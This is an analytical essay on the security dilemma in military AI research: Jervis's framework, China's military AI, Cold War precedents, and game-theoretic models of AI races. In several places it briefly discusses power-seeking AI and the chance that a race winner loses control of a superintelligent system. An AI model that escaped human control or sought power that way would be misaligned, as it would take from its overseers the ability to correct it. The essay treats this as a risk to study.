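# The security dilemma of military AI research: national survival, commercial competition and safety

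## What a security dilemma is and why AI is prone to one

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe, so they respond and all of them may end up worse off. The idea comes from international relations, where scholars use it to explain arms races and some wars between states that would have preferred peace. It now appears in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Governments that fund military AI research commonly defend it as protection against a rival that might otherwise be the only one with the technology, and the rival can defend its own programme the same way.

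Military AI takes several forms. Decision-support systems analyse data and propose targets or plans for a human to approve. Target-recognition software picks out vehicles, launchers or people in images and other sensor data. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Cyber tools find weaknesses in computer networks, either to exploit an adversary's or to repair one's own. The newest are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, which companies build mainly for civilian customers and then adapt for classified government use. OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these general models, which can plan, reason and coordinate, from narrow applications such as image recognition and the last stages of targeting. It adds that the boundary is blurring as general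 systems take over specialised work.

### The dilemma in Herz and Jervis

The political scientist John Herz (1950) named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Writing early in the Cold War, he treated the nuclear standoff as an extreme case of a very old problem. Groups that live side by side with no authority above them must each worry that the others will attack, dominate or annihilate them. Each gathers power to escape the power of the others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which renews the original fear. In this account, the lack of a common authority, which scholars call anarchy, is enough to start the cycle even if no group is aggressive.

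Robert Jervis developed the idea in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A person can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but burglars, but a state can seldom protect itself without threatening others. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy strong enough to do that could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany built a large fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that German naval superiority would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea could bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct, because the German fleet did threaten Britain, but Germany's colonies and trade were already vulnerable to the British fleet.

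Good intentions do little to help, because other governments cannot see them or count on them to last. Leaders change, and no government can bind its successors. Leaders also tend to assume that everyone knows their arms are defensive. Jervis cites a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that founded NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed at the hearing that a nation with no plans for aggression had no cause to fear the alliance, and he quoted the Bible on the guilty who flee when no one pursues them. On that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence that the Soviet Union was aggressive.

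If anarchy is constant but war is not, Jervis asks, "why are we not all dead?" Part of his answer is that states are harder to kill than people. In his view, the strongest driver of the dilemma is a state's fear of what it would lose if it held back and others did not, and a state that can survive such a mistake has less to fear. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could watch disturbances on the Continent from its island and act late. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not wait, and so claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' politics. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb was also about whether the country could survive falling behind. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. Much of the present disagreement over whether to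 slow military AI research is about how large a rival's lead a state could survive.

### Two variables and four situations

Jervis then asks when it is true that one state's gain in security is another's loss. He finds that two things matter most.

The offence-defence balance is whether a technology makes attacking easier or harder relative to defending. Jervis divides it into cost and timing. Cost is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. If defence is cheaper, each response can be smaller than the build-up that prompted it, and an arms race tends to die down. Timing is whether a state, with the forces it already has, does better to strike first or to wait. If striking first is better, a crisis can become a war that neither government wanted.

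Beliefs about the balance between offence and defence can do as much harm as the balance itself. European leaders before 1914 had watched Bismarck win short, cheap wars and expected the next war to favour the attacker too. They recruited allies in advance, reacted sharply to one another's military budgets, and felt strong pressure to move first once war seemed likely. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis writes that if the combatants had known this beforehand, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

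The other variable is distinguishability, meaning whether the weapons and policies that protect a state also equip it to attack. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga, who took part in the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought the distinction hopeless because whether a weapon looks offensive depends on which end of it you are facing. Jervis concedes that there is no precise definition. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. He still thinks rough comparisons are possible, because a line of forts cannot occupy a neighbour's land, and heavy mobile guns are most useful to an army that means to break through such a line. Where governments can make these comparisons, peaceful states can recognise one another, an aggressor's purchases give warning, and negotiators can identify specific weapons to ban.

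Together the two variables yield four situations, which Jervis calls worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first | The dilemma remains, but states with moderate security demands can all be fairly safe |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No dilemma, though aggression is still possible; purchases of attacking weapons give warning | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy attacking weapons |

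Jervis judges that most of history comes closest to the upper right of the table. He thinks Europe before 1914 comes closest to the upper left, but only because its leaders misunderstood the technology of the time. Had they understood it, he argues, they would have been at the lower right. His stable case for the nuclear age is one in which both superpowers rely on submarine-launched missiles. These can destroy cities in retaliation but are of little use against the other side's submarines, so each government can build as many as it likes without weakening the other's ability to strike back. This stability lasts only as long as submarines stay hard to find and neither side takes limited nuclear war seriously.

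### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Awareness of the dilemma can also lead a state to misjudge an aggressor. British leaders in the 1930s believed Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of how they understood the outbreak of the First World War. Jervis thinks their policy would have suited a Germany content with its place, but that it helped to destroy Europe. In an earlier book on misperception, he described the two opposite ways a policy towards a rival can go wrong. MIT OpenCourseWare's course note *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017) sets them out side by side.

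In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes a rival and expects it to comply. The rival, frightened or angry, becomes more aggressive. The first state concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder, and this continues until two governments with only minor differences are close to war. In the deterrence model, a state makes a concession, and the rival infers that threats work and demands more. When the state finally sets a limit, the rival does not believe it and exceeds it. Conciliation is the remedy for a spiral but causes the problem in the deterrence model, so a government has to know which of the two it is in.

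According to the note, firmness is safest when the other state is an aggressor and knows it, when its claims are illegitimate, when it is strong, and when the thing it wants would add to its power to take more. A lead in computing power seems to meet the last condition, which is a serious argument for keeping going. It is much harder to establish whether the rival is an aggressor at all. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If so, American urgency could help create the competitor the United States fears, though China could take American restraint for weakness if that judgement is wrong.

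Better understanding alone could not stop every spiral, though. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera points out in *Three Types of Spirals* that a state may take measures for its own security knowing that they threaten someone else. Neither side has misread anything in such a case, so reassurance would have to change military forces as well as perceptions.

### Where AI falls

Distinguishability is the easier of the two variables to judge for AI. A general model that schedules spare parts for an air force may also be able to search an enemy network for weaknesses or help to rank targets. The national security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed mentioned faster logistics and intelligence among AI's benefits, and cyberattacks that undermine defence among its dangers. AI is also an unusually broad dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military applications.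 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) observe in *Superintelligence Strategy* that it reaches into virtually every sector, including finance, healthcare and defence.

Jervis's distinction between offensive and defensive weapons relies on physical limits. Forts cannot move, and short-range aircraft cannot reach deep into enemy territory. Software has no comparable limits. He classes systems that warn of an attack as defensive, but recognition software that spots troops massing on a border could also help search for an enemy's mobile missile launchers. AI also reduces the warning that peaceful states would otherwise get. Jervis expected that warning to come from procurement, since offensive weapons almost always take time to build and are hard to hide. But a government that already has a capable model in service may only need to give it a different task.

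AI strength is also hard to measure. At the London naval conference of 1930, a Japanese spokesman protested that the United States would allow his country only 60 percent of the American strength in heavy cruisers instead of 70, a gap that in his view kept open the possibility of an American attack. The two governments disagreed about the ratio, but both could count cruisers. Rendall and colleagues argue that nobody can count AI this way, and that existing tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Rival governments are therefore likely to reach different conclusions about who is ahead. A secret cyberattack could also have disabled part of one side's forces before a confrontation without that side's knowledge, and two states might go to war each believing that it had a good chance of winning. Hardware is easier to observe than software, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose that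 states track advanced AI chips much as they track fissile material. But an inventory of chips shows how much computing power a country has and very little about how the country uses it.

Analysts disagree about how AI will affect the offence-defence balance. Some of those whom Rendall and colleagues survey expect it to favour attackers, for instance by helping states or terrorists to invent new biological weapons. Others fear that it could find submarines and mobile launchers, or make possible a missile defence that lets nothing through. Between nuclear powers, such a defence could help an attacker. As Jervis explained, where peace rests on each side's ability to retaliate, a state that can shield its own cities is free to threaten everybody else's. Pruet and colleagues illustrate how fast such a change might come with a scenario, though they decline to predict dates. If AI sped up research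 on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, the following decade would bring a century's worth of progress, and detection would exceed the expectations behind America's new Columbia-class missile submarines before the last of the twelve made its first deployment.

James Fearon, a political scientist who has written on AI and nuclear deterrence, is less worried. Rendall and colleagues report that he thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Other sceptics expect espionage to wipe out any lead before it becomes decisive. In cyber operations, AI can improve a network's defences as well as break them.

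None of these forecasts about the nuclear balance rests on experience with the systems in question, so none should be treated as settled. We can say with more confidence that AI belongs in the upper row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive forces look alike. It is unknown whether AI belongs on the dangerous left or the more tolerable right, and the answer may well differ between uses such as network defence and the search for submarines. This uncertainty is itself a hazard. Rendall and colleagues note that fears of a first strike, even unjustified ones, could make states quick to attack in a crisis, which is roughly what happened to the general staffs of 1914. They also worry that very rapid progress might give one state a decisive advantage over its rivals. States that feared such a shift have in the past resorted to preventive war.

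### Survival and competitiveness

Those who argue for continuing the research appeal to two motives, often in the same sentence. National survival means avoiding defeat, coercion or destruction by another state. Commercial competitiveness means keeping revenue, market share and a technical lead, for a company or a whole national industry. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar distinction. They argue that states may threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance to secure their own survival, and they treat competitiveness as an interest beyond survival. However, they include AI-enabled weapons as well as chip factories under competitiveness, which shows how easily the two motives overlap.

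There is a good reason for the overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues reason that if AI can do the work of skilled employees, a country's economic power will depend on how capable its systems are and how many chips it has to run them on. A domestic chip industry would then be both a commercial and a military asset. Pruet and colleagues argue from history that general-purpose inventions and long-run shifts in economic strength have often moved the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The marine chronometer, an instrument for commercial navigation, soon let European navies threaten nations that had been safe from them. Steamships and quinine extended the reach of European armies. These examples are well chosen, but they are not a systematic test. OpenAI also sells the kind of general-purpose model whose importance the paper stresses. Still, it is hard to deny that a rich and inventive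 economy can support a strong military.

The motives differ most in the consequences of failure. A company that falls behind loses customers and may win them back, while a state that loses a war may not get a second chance. A commercial lead does not in itself threaten another country's existence, so competition for it need not produce a security dilemma, though it can make an existing one worse. Jervis writes that where a military-industrial complex gives a government reasons to value arms for their own sake, even states that want only to keep what they have will find cooperation especially hard.

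Commercial and security motives conflict when a firm sells to a rival state. Selling advanced chips or models abroad earns the firm revenue and protects its market share, but the products may strengthen the armed forces that its own government is trying to stay ahead of. This is the usual argument for export controls. The seller can also make a security argument for trade, since Jervis notes that a state can give another less reason to attack by supplying goods that an attack would cut off. He does not think this restraint is very strong, at least between large and diverse economies, and points out that the United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the Second World War.

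Military and commercial motives can also lead to different positions on limits on use. A defence ministry that fears defeat will want to use a model for anything the law allows. The company that built the model may want to rule out certain uses, perhaps because it considers the model too unreliable for them, or because its staff and civilian customers would object. But it may also decide that the contract is worth more than the limits, and if it keeps them, a competitor may supply what it refused.

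## The argument that a state cannot afford to stop

Officials who defend military AI research often give their reasons in a sentence or two that leaves out several steps. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI can give a country's armed forces a large advantage.
2. Rival states will go on developing it.
3. No one could verify a ban, so a state that stopped would not know whether its rivals had stopped too.
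4. A state that falls behind puts its survival at risk.
5. Therefore the state must continue its research.

People who dislike this argument's conclusion may still accept much of its reasoning. M. Shahzaib Hassan, an arms control researcher in Islamabad, wants governments to limit autonomous weapons together. But in *The Prisoner's Dilemma of AI Militarism*, published in Modern Diplomacy, he describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. He writes that no government wants to be the only one disarmed.

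Some of the argument's premises have stronger evidence than others, so each needs a separate test. The strength of the evidence also varies with the kind of AI, because a drone's guidance software and a future superintelligence raise very different questions.

### Military advantage and the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the usual evidence for the first premise. *Offset-X Evolved* (2025), by the US think tank SCSP, reports a common view among the officials, technologists and military planners SCSP consulted that the future of war has already arrived in Ukraine and that allied forces are not ready for it. According to Defense One (2026), the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat report found that AI had influenced targeting and streamlined decisions in recent conflicts, and called this a significant shift in warfare. Their 2025 report had highlighted Russia's use of AI on the battlefield,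 particularly against drones.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will upset nuclear deterrence, but he accepts that new technology can matter in conventional war. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he writes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold up Russian advances.

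However, his examples are about drones, which need not contain much AI. Human pilots steer most of the small drones over Ukraine through a radio link or a fibre-optic cable. AI helps them most when jamming breaks the radio link, because onboard software can track a target the pilot has already chosen and steer the drone the rest of the way. AI also helps analysts search video and other intelligence for targets. Neither Fearon nor the think tank separates AI's contribution from that of cheap aircraft, trained crews and sheer numbers, so the war is stronger evidence for the value of drones than for the value of AI.

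Advantages in Ukraine have also tended to be short-lived. Writers in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), have stressed how quickly each side there innovates. *China-Taiwan Update, August 25, 2026*, by the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, reports that these writers concluded the PLA must change how it buys equipment so that it can react faster. Short-lived advantages are a good reason to continue research, since an army that stopped would soon be relying on methods its enemy had learned to defeat. But they also mean that the side that is behind can often catch up.

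Fearon gives two further reasons to expect a limited advantage. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm has to go through procurement, manufacturing and training, which involve thousands of small decisions. He suspects that the largest gains may go to the country that uses AI to make its arms industry more efficient. He also guesses that better surveillance and targeting will favour defenders on land, because attackers expose themselves when they cross open ground. So the first premise is sound for conventional war, where an army without AI would probably be at a disadvantage. But no advantage seen in Ukraine so far would be large enough to settle a war between major powers.

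### China's "intelligentized" warfare

In American debate, the rival in the second premise is usually China. The PLA calls its aim "intelligentized" warfare. According to the Pentagon's annual report on China, quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*, Chinese planners expect the next revolution in military affairs to come when armed forces fully integrate AI, big data and advanced computing.

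The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. It published its 2026 annual report on 18 November. According to a summary by SANA, the Syrian state news agency, the Commission found that in this year's exercises the PLA practised combining crewed and uncrewed systems, used AI to recognise targets and divide fire among them, and tested decision-support systems for commanders. China also displayed a drone-swarm system called Atlas, autonomous underwater vehicles, and the Jiutian, an aircraft that can release small drones and coordinate them.

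The Commission also described weaknesses in China's position. China still trails in the most advanced chips, and Chinese researchers see a shortage of varied, real-world data as an obstacle to teaching uncrewed systems to recognise what they see. Russia's experience with drones in Ukraine could supply some of that data. The wider military build-up has continued despite Xi Jinping's purges of the armed forces. The defence journalist Bill Gertz reports in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* that the Commission found steady progress towards readiness for an invasion of Taiwan in 2027.

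Readers should allow for the Commission's point of view. *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, a summary of an earlier annual report by the Commission, written by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the Commission's stance on China as generally hardline. In 2024, as Rendall and colleagues recount, the Commission urged the government to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people.

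Chinese sources do, though, support the Commission's account of the PLA's intentions. In China Military Online's July video *Train For Future Battlefield* (2026), the narrator calls the importance of unmanned equipment in recent regional conflicts "self-evident" and promises that Chinese forces will do "whatever it takes" to be able to win a future war. *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026), which China Military Online released two weeks later, shows soldiers exercising with robot dogs and drones. Liang's *PLA to mark 99th anniversary with equipment leap, combat readiness* (2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, describes a promotional film in which robotic "wolves" carry rocket launchers up a beach.

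PLA theorists make a similar argument. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a study by Chai Shan, a Chinese military author, who calls intelligentized air combat the inevitable future of air warfare. He expects uncrewed aircraft to lead formations under the control of AI decision-making systems. A US Air Force think tank examined the study and judged that it had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy".

This evidence shows what the PLA wants more clearly than what it can do. PLA media report that young fighter pilots in one brigade now train with "loyal wingmen", drones that fly alongside a crewed aircraft. According to Indian Defense News' *AI-Powered Loyal Wingmen Join Chinese Fighter Pilot Training* (2026), this training takes place in ground simulators, although a US Air Force study found that PLA units had begun validating such tactics as early as 2024. ISW's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics*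 (2026) describes the PLA's drone swarms only as platforms that "claim to use AI".

China is almost certainly working on military AI now. It is harder to know whether it would continue if the United States stopped, because the United States never has. The same ISW paper reports that China's large fixed-wing drones resemble American ones and that PLA commentators frequently cite US operations as examples of effective unmanned combat, a hint that China partly follows American behaviour. Some of the Chinese work that Americans give as their reason to continue may therefore be a response to earlier American programmes. Even so, China might not stop if the United States did, because it also has Taiwan in mind and has already paid for much of what it is building.

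### The disputed race to superintelligence

People often conflate China's military programme with an alleged race by Beijing to build superintelligence and use it to dominate the world. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, disputes that Beijing is racing to do this in his 2026 book chapter "The most dangerous fiction". In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

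Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing, and do not yet see secrecy or technology controls on the scale of those in the nuclear arms race. They add that much of the American lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compare it with past cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain from competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. They say that some of those who warn of a race probably believe in it, while others may be exaggerating the danger on purpose.

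The Commission's own research gives this view some support. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) describes an AI strategy built around openly released models and China's factories. Companies use the models in manufacturing, collect data from that use, and gain an advantage that depends less and less on having the best chips. A country could follow that strategy and become a formidable industrial and military power without trying to be first to superintelligence.

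There is also evidence on the other side. Defense One reports that in 2025 American intelligence agencies described a Chinese national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030, though influence and superintelligence are different goals. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. China may also be about to introduce the technology controls it has lacked. On 10 November 2026, a month after Rendall and colleagues wrote, the USCC bulletin reported that China had proposed rules to restrict exports of its frontier models. Such rules would suit a government preparing to race, but also one that wanted to protect its companies or respond to American export controls.

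If Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is correct, it weakens the case for a crash programme to build superintelligence before China does. Such a programme could also provoke the Chinese effort it was meant to beat. The case for research on drones or decision-support systems would be as strong as before, because China's work on those is documented.

### Two precedents: the missile gap and Biopreparat

Public signs can mislead in either direction, and the Cold War provides a well-known example of each.

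The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket of the same family. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production. Some American forecasts put the Soviet arsenal at several hundred missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". After American satellites photographed Soviet territory, intelligence analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers by September 1961. The United States was ahead, but it still deployed about a thousand Minuteman missiles. Many historians think that Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the Soviet disadvantage.

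The second case concerns biological weapons. The United States gave up its own in 1969, and a 1972 convention banned their development, production and stockpiling but included no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, hiding much of the work in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he had believed the Americans had a secret programme of their own.

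Those who think the superintelligence race is an American invention fear another missile gap, in which the United States armed against a Soviet lead that did not exist. Those who distrust any ban on AI fear another Biopreparat, the Soviet program that secretly developed biological weapons after a treaty had banned them. The two cases differed largely in what outsiders could observe. Satellites could photograph missile launchers but could not distinguish a vaccine plant from a weapons plant.

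Most military AI is closer to the vaccine plant, which supports the third premise. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military uses are so closely integrated, and often so alike, that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. The largest models are a partial exception, because training them takes big data centres that are hard to hide. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

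But the difficulty of verifying a complete ban does not rule out narrower limits that are easier to check. The Soviet case also gives the fourth premise less support than it seems to. Cheating for almost two decades against a rival that had stopped never gave the Soviet Union the means to conquer the United States, which still had its nuclear forces. A treaty that also covered those forces would have been far riskier.

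### Falling behind a nuclear power

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that a state behind in AI would face conquest. They would no longer protect it if AI could locate its submarines and mobile launchers or intercept their missiles.

Fearon replies that a successful disarming strike would need an enormous number of things to go right at once. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, road-mobile missiles, bombers and hidden stores of weapons within a short time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and computers would have to work as intended in an operation that nobody could rehearse against the real target. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker had to destroy 50 launchers and had a 99 percent chance against each one, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying them all would be 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60 percent, leaving roughly a 40 percent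 chance that at least one would survive to fire at a city. Fearon also doubts that even a very capable AI could estimate these chances reliably without real tests.

The defender could also deploy decoys and move its launchers at random, so that no amount of intelligence would reveal a pattern. Fearon cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be beyond any computer. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, Fearon notes, the nuclear powers could move their missile submarines into large inland lakes, out of reach of the forces that hunt them at sea. A cyberattack on the command network, by contrast, could cut off many launchers at once. Fearon proposes isolating the network more strictly from outside connections and backing up encryption with printed tables of random codes. He adds that the loss of communications would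 probably be temporary, so an attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

He is equally doubtful about a perfect defence. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a bomb could instead arrive in a smuggler's shipment or on an underwater drone released near a port. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

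Fearon argues that nuclear weapons make North Korea quite secure against invasion, even though it has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the population of the United States. He compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, decided by size and skill. Conflict between nuclear powers, he writes, is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear escalation, and the side that cares more can outbid the stronger side. An AI lead would make a country stronger but would not necessarily increase its resolve.

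Fearon's argument has limits, some of which he acknowledges. Countermeasures cost money and take time, and rushing to restore a threatened deterrent could be dangerous. In a severe crisis, each side might fear that the other was about to strike. The argument also does not apply to states without nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the first stage of an attack on Taiwan. The fourth premise is therefore most persuasive for places like Ukraine and Taiwan, which have no nuclear weapons, and least persuasive for the United States and China, the two leaders in AI.

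Superintelligence is the hardest case. Rendall and colleagues think Fearon is too quick to discount it, since a threat can be real even if it is hard to conceive of. People who knew nothing of viruses could hardly have imagined modern biological warfare. They suggest that humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how people could defeat them. Fearon would answer that once we allow AI any power we can imagine, no policy offers protection. Racing would make little sense even then, because nobody could safely trust their own government with such power. Neither side can settle this with evidence, because no such system exists. But a state that is unsure has a reason to keep studying what advanced AI can do, if only to learn which countermeasures it needs.

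### The case for speed

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely in AI because a healthy lead would give it room for safety. It could "cash in" part of the lead by spending extra months on making its systems do what their designers intend, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The plan is appealing because a government that is sure of its lead has less reason to rush.

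Rendall and colleagues find several gaps in the plan. It assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that the Chinese government would then either give in to pressure or fall without unacceptable harm. It also assumes that Washington would want to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on it could also serve a dictator in the United States.

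Their own case against racing to AGI or superintelligence rests on three dangers. First, the United States might lose. Second, a race could start a war. They see reasons for doubt, since political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and neither nuclear power would lightly bomb the other's data centres. But governments took grave risks over Cuba in 1962 and might do so again if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Third, the winner might be unable to control what it had built. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey does not establish that the danger is real, but it is enough to complicate the fourth premise, because either winning or losing such a race could endanger a state's survival.

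Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in her chapter of the RAND collection that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long approach to AGI, when governments cannot tell how far others have got or what they intend. She compares it with 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between Washington and Moscow led to repeated crises. Faster progress would shorten this period, and AGI could then help governments predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions. Countries and companies would build their own simulation systems, but could agree on common ways to test them and present the results, so that rivals would at least start from similar forecasts.

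Kreps's proposal depends on openness as much as on speed. She assumes that governments could follow one another's progress through published evaluations, the amount of computing power in use and similar signs. She concedes that a state could lose out by disclosing its progress while its rival hid its own, and that China might prefer secrecy. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make both sides more secretive, which would undermine the openness she relies on. The missile gap supports her account of the danger better than it supports her remedy, because satellite photographs, not faster missile production, ended that uncertainty. Kreps also assumed in 2025 that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it comes much sooner, the uncertain period will be short even if states don't speed up their work.

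Even if all four premises are true, they show only that the state should not stop its research. A laboratory can spend another six months testing a targeting system, or study how to defend against a rival's system, without stopping. The first premise even gives a reason to test, because a weapon that fails in use confers no advantage. Some of the research could make both sides safer. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think rivals have the same reason to share methods for keeping advanced AI under control, since no state gains if another loses control of it.

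A government that wants to justify cutting tests short, or a strategy that puts speed first, as the Pentagon's did in January 2026, must also assume that the time saved will keep a rival from gaining a lead large and lasting enough to matter. This may well be true of a defence against drones that are already killing soldiers, since more soldiers die with every week of delay. It is much harder to believe of a system meant for a war that may never come, between countries that can already destroy each other.

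## How a race lowers safety: the formal models

A government can want its AI weapons to be reliable and still cut their testing short because it fears that a more careful programme would finish second. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to examine that fear. Most of the models in this literature have two players and a few invented numbers, and most are about AGI or superintelligence, not the drones and targeting software already in service. But anyone who builds one has to specify exactly why a state would race, and readers can then see what would have to change before it slowed down.

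### Two games that look alike

Suppose two states must each decide whether to build a dangerous new weapon or hold back. In the tables below, a higher number is a better outcome, and the first number in each cell is State A's. The first table shows a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. So A builds no matter what B does. B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

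In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too. The numbers in the next table come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024).

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A builds** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B builds, A still does better to build. But if B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back and only 2 by building. Mutual restraint and mutual building are both stable here, since neither state can gain by changing its choice alone.

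Suppose inspectors convince A that B will hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, A still has reason to build, because it would get 5 by building and 3 by holding back. Only a change in the payoffs would remove that reason. For instance, if other countries could punish a lone builder harshly enough to cut its payoff from 5 to 2, the game would become a trust dilemma. The inspectors' assurance would then be enough to persuade A to hold back, because it would get more by holding back than by building alone.

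A does not need to be sure that B will hold back. If p is the probability that B does, A's expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from building. Holding back is therefore better when p is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that the more both sides prefer mutual restraint to a race, the less confidence each needs, so inspections can be far from perfect. They add that their analysis would hold even if the preference were mild. The game would still be a trust dilemma, but a much harder one to solve. If mutual restraint were worth 2.2 instead of 10, A would have to be more than 83 percent confident that B would hold back.

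### Which game fits superintelligence?

Katzke and Futerman base their payoffs on the beliefs of those who advocate a race. These advocates assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that even the winner would then be in danger from a rival's attack, a loss of control or a seizure of power at home. They think loss of control is especially likely if the winner's advantage is decisive. Slow progress would let other states keep up, so a decisive advantage would require very rapid improvement, which would leave little time to work out methods of control.

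A government that believed all this would want nobody to build superintelligence, but it might still build one itself. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers a Chinese system as bad as losing control of its own. Building is then the safer choice, unless monitoring could bring the chance of a Chinese system below 10 percent.

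*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), by three researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff A. The other receives B, because it can still adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, the harm they expect from misuse, loss of control or war.

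Consider a country whose rival keeps to the baseline pace. By accelerating, it raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain of 0.5 − x. Being first instead of second is worth A − B. It therefore gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If the rival has already accelerated, both countries bear the cost c anyway, so a country loses nothing more by accelerating too. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the inequality holds. If c is larger than the left-hand side, mutual caution is also stable, and the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as a trust dilemma.

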